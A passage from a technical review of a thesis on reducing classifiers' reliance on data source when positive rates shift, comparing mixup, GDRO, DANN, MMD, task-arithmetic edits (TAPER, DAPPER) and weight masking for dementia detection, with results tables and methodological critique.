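| DistMatch, EDA | 0.054 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Fourfold, mixup | 0.097 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Fourfold, resampling | 0.045 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Fourfold, EDA | 0.038 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

DistMatch with mixup raised the worst-case score by 0.21, but fourfold mixup without balancing raised it by 0.16, so much of the improvement seems to come from mixup itself. The best-case score also rose. Equal positive rates alone would not explain this, because source cues still help in the best case. On two of the tasks, plain RoBERTa made 20 passes through about 800 texts and may have memorised many of them. Mixup makes memorising harder because it produces new combinations of texts.

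Fourfold EDA has the smallest mean absolute slope in the table, 0.038, but its classifiers perform poorly. On hate speech at a training alpha of 0.2, the best-case and worst-case scores are both 0.50. That is chance level if half of the test texts are positive, and the accuracy of a classifier at chance level can't fall much when the positive rates change.

Fourfold resampling uses exact copies and does about as badly, so the word-level edits are probably not the main reason for the low scores. On two of the tasks, the networks made 20 passes through the enlarged data, which meant training on versions of the same text at least 80 times. They may have memorised the texts, or training may have failed altogether.

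### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation changes the quantity that training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all texts, whereas GDRO minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over g of [average loss in group g]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. If the groups are the four combinations of source and label, the 40 positive texts from source 1 are only 5% of the texts that ordinary training averages over. In GDRO, they determine the loss whenever the network does worst on them. GDRO loses its effect once a network fits all the training texts, because every group's loss is then close to zero.

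| RoBERTa training method | Mean absolute slope | Signed reliance | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| GDRO | 0.132 | 0.109 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| MMD | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| DANN | 0.247 | −0.247 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Signed reliance keeps the direction of the effect. A positive value means the classifier still favours texts from the source with the higher positive rate in training, and a negative value means it ranks them too low.

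The comparison with plain RoBERTa overstates the benefit of these methods. On two of the tasks, the other networks trained for only 3 passes through the data instead of 20, except DANN on the clinical notes, which trained for 6. Compared with the thesis's other plain RoBERTa baseline, which averages 0.67 in the worst case, GDRO gains about 0.01 and MMD about 0.09.

### Training against a source classifier

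Domain-adversarial training of neural networks (DANN) attaches a source classifier to the encoder, next to the label classifier. The source classifier learns to recognise the source from the encoder's output. The encoder learns to help the label classifier and hinder the source classifier:

encoder loss = label loss − k × source loss

The constant k sets the strength of the adversarial part. In practice, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the source classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder.

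In Ding's tests, DANN reversed the sign of the slopes. On drug abuse, the slopes were 0.290 at a training alpha of 0.2 and −0.310 at an alpha of 5, compared with −0.044 and 0.029 for plain RoBERTa. DANN's best-case AUPRC at those two alphas was 0.36 and 0.35. Chance would give about 0.5, because half of the test texts were positive, so the classifiers did much worse than chance when the test alpha matched training and much better when the sources swapped roles.

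This is overcorrection, but it goes beyond the effect of removing source information. In the two-coordinate erasure example, equalising the sources' averages lowered performance under the training rates but left it well above chance. With DANN, the sources also remained easy to distinguish, as shown by a two-dimensional plot of clinical note embeddings in which a clear line separated the two hospitals.

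The reversed slopes and the clear line may both have arisen because the encoder swapped the sources' positions instead of mixing them, although Ding did not check for this. Swapping can lower the encoder's loss further than mixing can, because the source classifier's loss is 0.69 when it gives two equally common sources equal probability, but 4.6 when it gives the correct source a probability of only 1%. If training stops after a swap, before the classifiers adapt, the label classifier treats texts from the high-rate source as if they came from the low-rate one.

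Adversarial training does not always fail this way. *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning* describes a test on patient records, rather than texts, from four English hospital groups. The networks predicted COVID-19 from data with clear site-specific patterns. On held-out patients from the same hospitals, the adversarial network had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.882, compared with 0.891 for an ordinary network. The confidence intervals overlap, so any loss in performance was small.

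### Matching the sources' averages

Maximum mean discrepancy gives the encoder a fixed target instead of an opponent. It measures how far apart the sources' average embeddings are:

MMD = ‖ average of φ(x) in source 0 − average of φ(x) in source 1 ‖

Here φ(x) is the embedding of text x. Training adds the squared distance to the label loss:

total loss = label loss + 0.25 × MMD²

Swapping the two sources leaves the distance unchanged, so the encoder gains nothing from it. The penalty is smallest when the averages coincide.

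MMD had the lowest mean absolute slope in the table, 0.054. On drug abuse, the slopes were −0.007 and −0.004, and the plotted embeddings of the two hospitals overlapped. MMD worked less well on hate speech, where slopes of −0.118 and 0.066 show that the networks still relied partly on the old positive rates.

The MMD penalty conflicts with the label in the same way as linear erasure. Suppose the positive rates are 0.5 and 0.1, and the average positive and negative embeddings are a distance d apart. Even if the encoder removes all style information, the penalty is still 0.25 × (0.4d)² = 0.04d².

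A developer could avoid this conflict by calculating the distance separately for positive and negative texts. More recently, Tan and colleagues used counterfactual invariance, the idea that a prediction should stay the same if only the source of a text were different, to derive a training objective for changing positive rates. Ordinary training was also vulnerable in their evaluation, but simple resampling beat the more complicated methods they tested.

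### Subtracting the source from a network's weights

Task Arithmetic for Provenance Effect Reduction (TAPER) edits a network after fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained network with weights θ_pre to predict the label. The changes in its weights are τ_label = θ_label − θ_pre.
2. Fine-tune another copy of the pretrained network to predict the source. Its changes are τ_source = θ_source − θ_pre.
3. Subtract a multiple of the source changes:

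θ_new = θ_pre + τ_label − λ τ_source

The number λ sets the strength of the edit, and a value of 0 returns the original fine-tuned network.

The result depends on which source the second network treats as the positive class. TAPER chooses this source arbitrarily, while Dominance-Aligned Polarized Provenance Effect Reduction (DAPPER) always chooses the one with the higher proportion of positive examples in the training data.

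For example, in the linear model from the discussion of omitted-variable bias, the section heading received a weight of −0.24, although it had no effect within either source. A linear model gives the heading a weight of −0.6 when it predicts source 0, the high-rate source, and 0.6 when it predicts source 1.

| Class predicted by the source model | λ | Heading's weight after the edit |
|---|---|---|
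| either source | 0 | −0.24 |
| source 0 (as in DAPPER) | 0.4 | 0 |
| source 0 (as in DAPPER) | 1 | 0.36 |
| source 1 | 1 | −0.84 |

In this example, the correct λ is 0.4, the difference between the positive rates. A value of 1 overcorrects, and predicting the wrong source makes the original bias worse. A neural network is not linear, so the difference in positive rates is not a reliable rule for choosing its λ.

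The results for Llama 2-7B fit the example. On cognitive distortion at a training alpha of 0.2, plain fine-tuning had a worst-case AUPRC of 0.57. With λ = 1, TAPER lowered it to 0.41, while DAPPER raised it to 0.63. RoBERTa was less sensitive to the choice of class. At the same alpha, TAPER slightly improved RoBERTa's worst-case scores on all three tasks, even though TAPER used the low-rate source as the positive class.

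Storing and subtracting all the weights of a large network takes a lot of memory. Ding therefore used low-rank adaptation for Llama 2, which writes the change to each adapted weight matrix as a product of two small matrices, B and A:

τ = B A

At rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The edit subtracts the source product, scaled by λ, from the label product, giving B_label A_label − λ B_source A_source.

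The source network's changes can also include information about the label, because Ding trained it on texts whose labels help to predict their source. Subtracting these changes may therefore also remove information useful for the task.

The SHAP values for RoBERTa on cognitive distortion are consistent with a partly selective edit. After DAPPER with λ = 1, the mean effect of "Uh" in diary sentences shrank by 65%, from −0.26 to −0.09, while that of "distressed" shrank by 43%, from 0.23 to 0.13. In the text messages, "distressed" had one of the largest effects before the edit, at 0.31, but was not among the top 30 tokens afterwards. The edit evidently weakened a useful word as well as the signs of speech.

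### Overcorrection in Llama 2

Ding tried values of λ from 0 to 2 and chose the one with the highest worst-case AUPRC for each network, dataset and training direction. The table shows the averages.

| Network | Mean absolute slope | Signed reliance | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, plain | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa, DAPPER | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2-7B, plain | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
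| Llama 2-7B, DAPPER | 0.121 | −0.118 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

For Llama 2, DAPPER produced the highest average worst-case score in the thesis, 0.88. But it left the mean absolute slope almost unchanged, because the edit replaced a reliance of 0.119 on the old positive rates with an almost equal reliance in the opposite direction. After the edit, the classifier does better when the sources swap roles than when nothing changes.

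The size of the effect differs by task. On cognitive distortion, the slope changed sign at a training alpha of 5, going from 0.214 to −0.269, as it had at 0.2. The slopes also changed sign on hate speech. On drug abuse, where plain Llama 2 was already robust, all the slopes stayed within 0.021 of zero.

Choosing λ by the worst-case score encourages this result. The worst-case test set has the opposite association between source and label, so a classifier that has learned that association does well on it. When Ding increased λ from zero, robustness and worst-case AUPRC at first improved together. At higher values, one improved while the other worsened, and at still higher values both fell sharply.

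Choosing λ on the test results also makes the scores somewhat optimistic. To check this, Ding estimated λ for each dataset as the average of the best values on the other two. For RoBERTa at a training alpha of 0.2, the best values were 1.2 on cognitive distortion and 0.8 on drug abuse, so the estimate for hate speech was 1.0, which was also the best value for that dataset. With estimated values, Llama 2's worst-case AUPRC still averages 0.87, so the gain does not depend on tuning λ to each dataset. However, the estimates also come from worst-case tests, so they favour overcorrection too.

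A default of λ = 1 would be risky. Llama 2 usually needed only 0.2 or 0.4, and with a training alpha of 0.2, its worst-case AUPRC on drug abuse fell from 0.96 to 0.57 at λ = 1. The same value of λ, like the same adjustment strength v, can have different effects in different models, because the source changes may be much larger relative to the label changes in one network than in another.

### Masking weights in dementia detection

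Weight masking sets selected weights to zero instead of subtracting a second network's changes. *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* (Sheng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a BERT classifier that detects dementia from transcripts of speech. The confounder was the speaker's gender. One of the two datasets, from DementiaBank, contains descriptions of the same picture by 290 people. The other contains 394 transcripts of interviews with 70 people.

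They started from an existing method, the Confounding Filter. It first trains a network on the main label, then retrains only the final classification layer to predict the confounder. For each weight it records the average size of the changes over b batches of training texts:

π_i = (1/b) Σ |Δφ_i|

The method then zeroes the original network's weights that have the largest π_i. Sheng and colleagues found that masking the classification layer alone was not enough. Their Extended Confounding Filter retrains progressively more layers, from the top down, and masks the 15% of weights that change most in each layer.

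Their other method, the Dual Filter, trains two copies of BERT, one on dementia and one on gender. It lists the k% of weights that change most in each copy, then masks the weights on both lists, those only on the gender list, or the whole gender list. The gender copy learns only from healthy speakers, so it cannot identify gender by recognising dementia, a safeguard that DAPPER's source network lacks.

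Alpha here is the dementia rate among women divided by the rate among men, and every main test used the reciprocal of the training alpha. On DementiaBank, with a training alpha of 0.2, masking 10% of the weights with the overlap of the two lists reduced the gap between men's and women's false positive rates from 0.23 to 0.03. AUPRC fell from 0.83 to 0.80, so the mask did not improve the ranking under the shift. The smaller gap alone does not prove that gender has less influence, because false positive rates depend on the classification threshold. A classifier that flags almost nobody also has a small gap.

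Masking worked better than methods that add trainable modules to the network. At a training alpha of 3, the Extended Confounding Filter had the best trade-off between AUPRC and the false positive gap on the interviews, and the Dual Filter had the best on DementiaBank. However, masking even a small part of the token embedding layer changed performance drastically.

The evidence that gender confounds these data is less clear than Sheng and colleagues suggest. AUPRC for men and women differed by 0.055 on the original DementiaBank data and by 0.068 after balancing. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to confounding that does not depend on the gender distribution. But as with the cognitive distortion data, one group could simply be harder to classify.

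The datasets were also small. DementiaBank has 290 transcripts, but each setting used 750 training, validation and test examples, so many of the examples were duplicates. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their findings and call for tests on larger datasets.

### The cost when no shift occurs

The logistic regressions give the clearest estimate of how much rebalancing lowers best-case performance, because the classifier stays the same. DistMatch with mixup lowered average best-case AUPRC by 0.05 with Sentence-BERT and by just under 0.04 with binary unigrams. If only the best and worst cases were possible, DistMatch with mixup would raise the expected score with either representation when the probability of the worst case was above about 40%. The threshold for backdoor adjustment was similar, at 43%.

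DAPPER has a larger downside for Llama 2. It raises the worst-case score by about 0.13 and lowers the best-case score by about 0.20, so the threshold is about 60%. On cognitive distortion, its best-case scores are 0.51 and 0.47, which are close to chance, compared with 0.81 and 0.85 without the edit. A hospital whose positive rates stayed the same would therefore have made a useful classifier almost useless by applying DAPPER.

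The effect of these methods on RoBERTa is harder to estimate. DistMatch with mixup, GDRO, MMD and DAPPER all have higher best-case averages than plain RoBERTa, but the plain networks in that comparison were probably overtrained. A fair comparison would train every method for the same number of passes over the data and use validation data to choose the stopping point.

When the sources have equal positive rates in the training data, DAPPER has no high-rate source to identify, so Ding tried each source in that role. The thesis's results section reports no significant effect at any λ, but its discussion says that DAPPER harmed robustness and worst-case performance. Neither account supports using DAPPER on balanced data.
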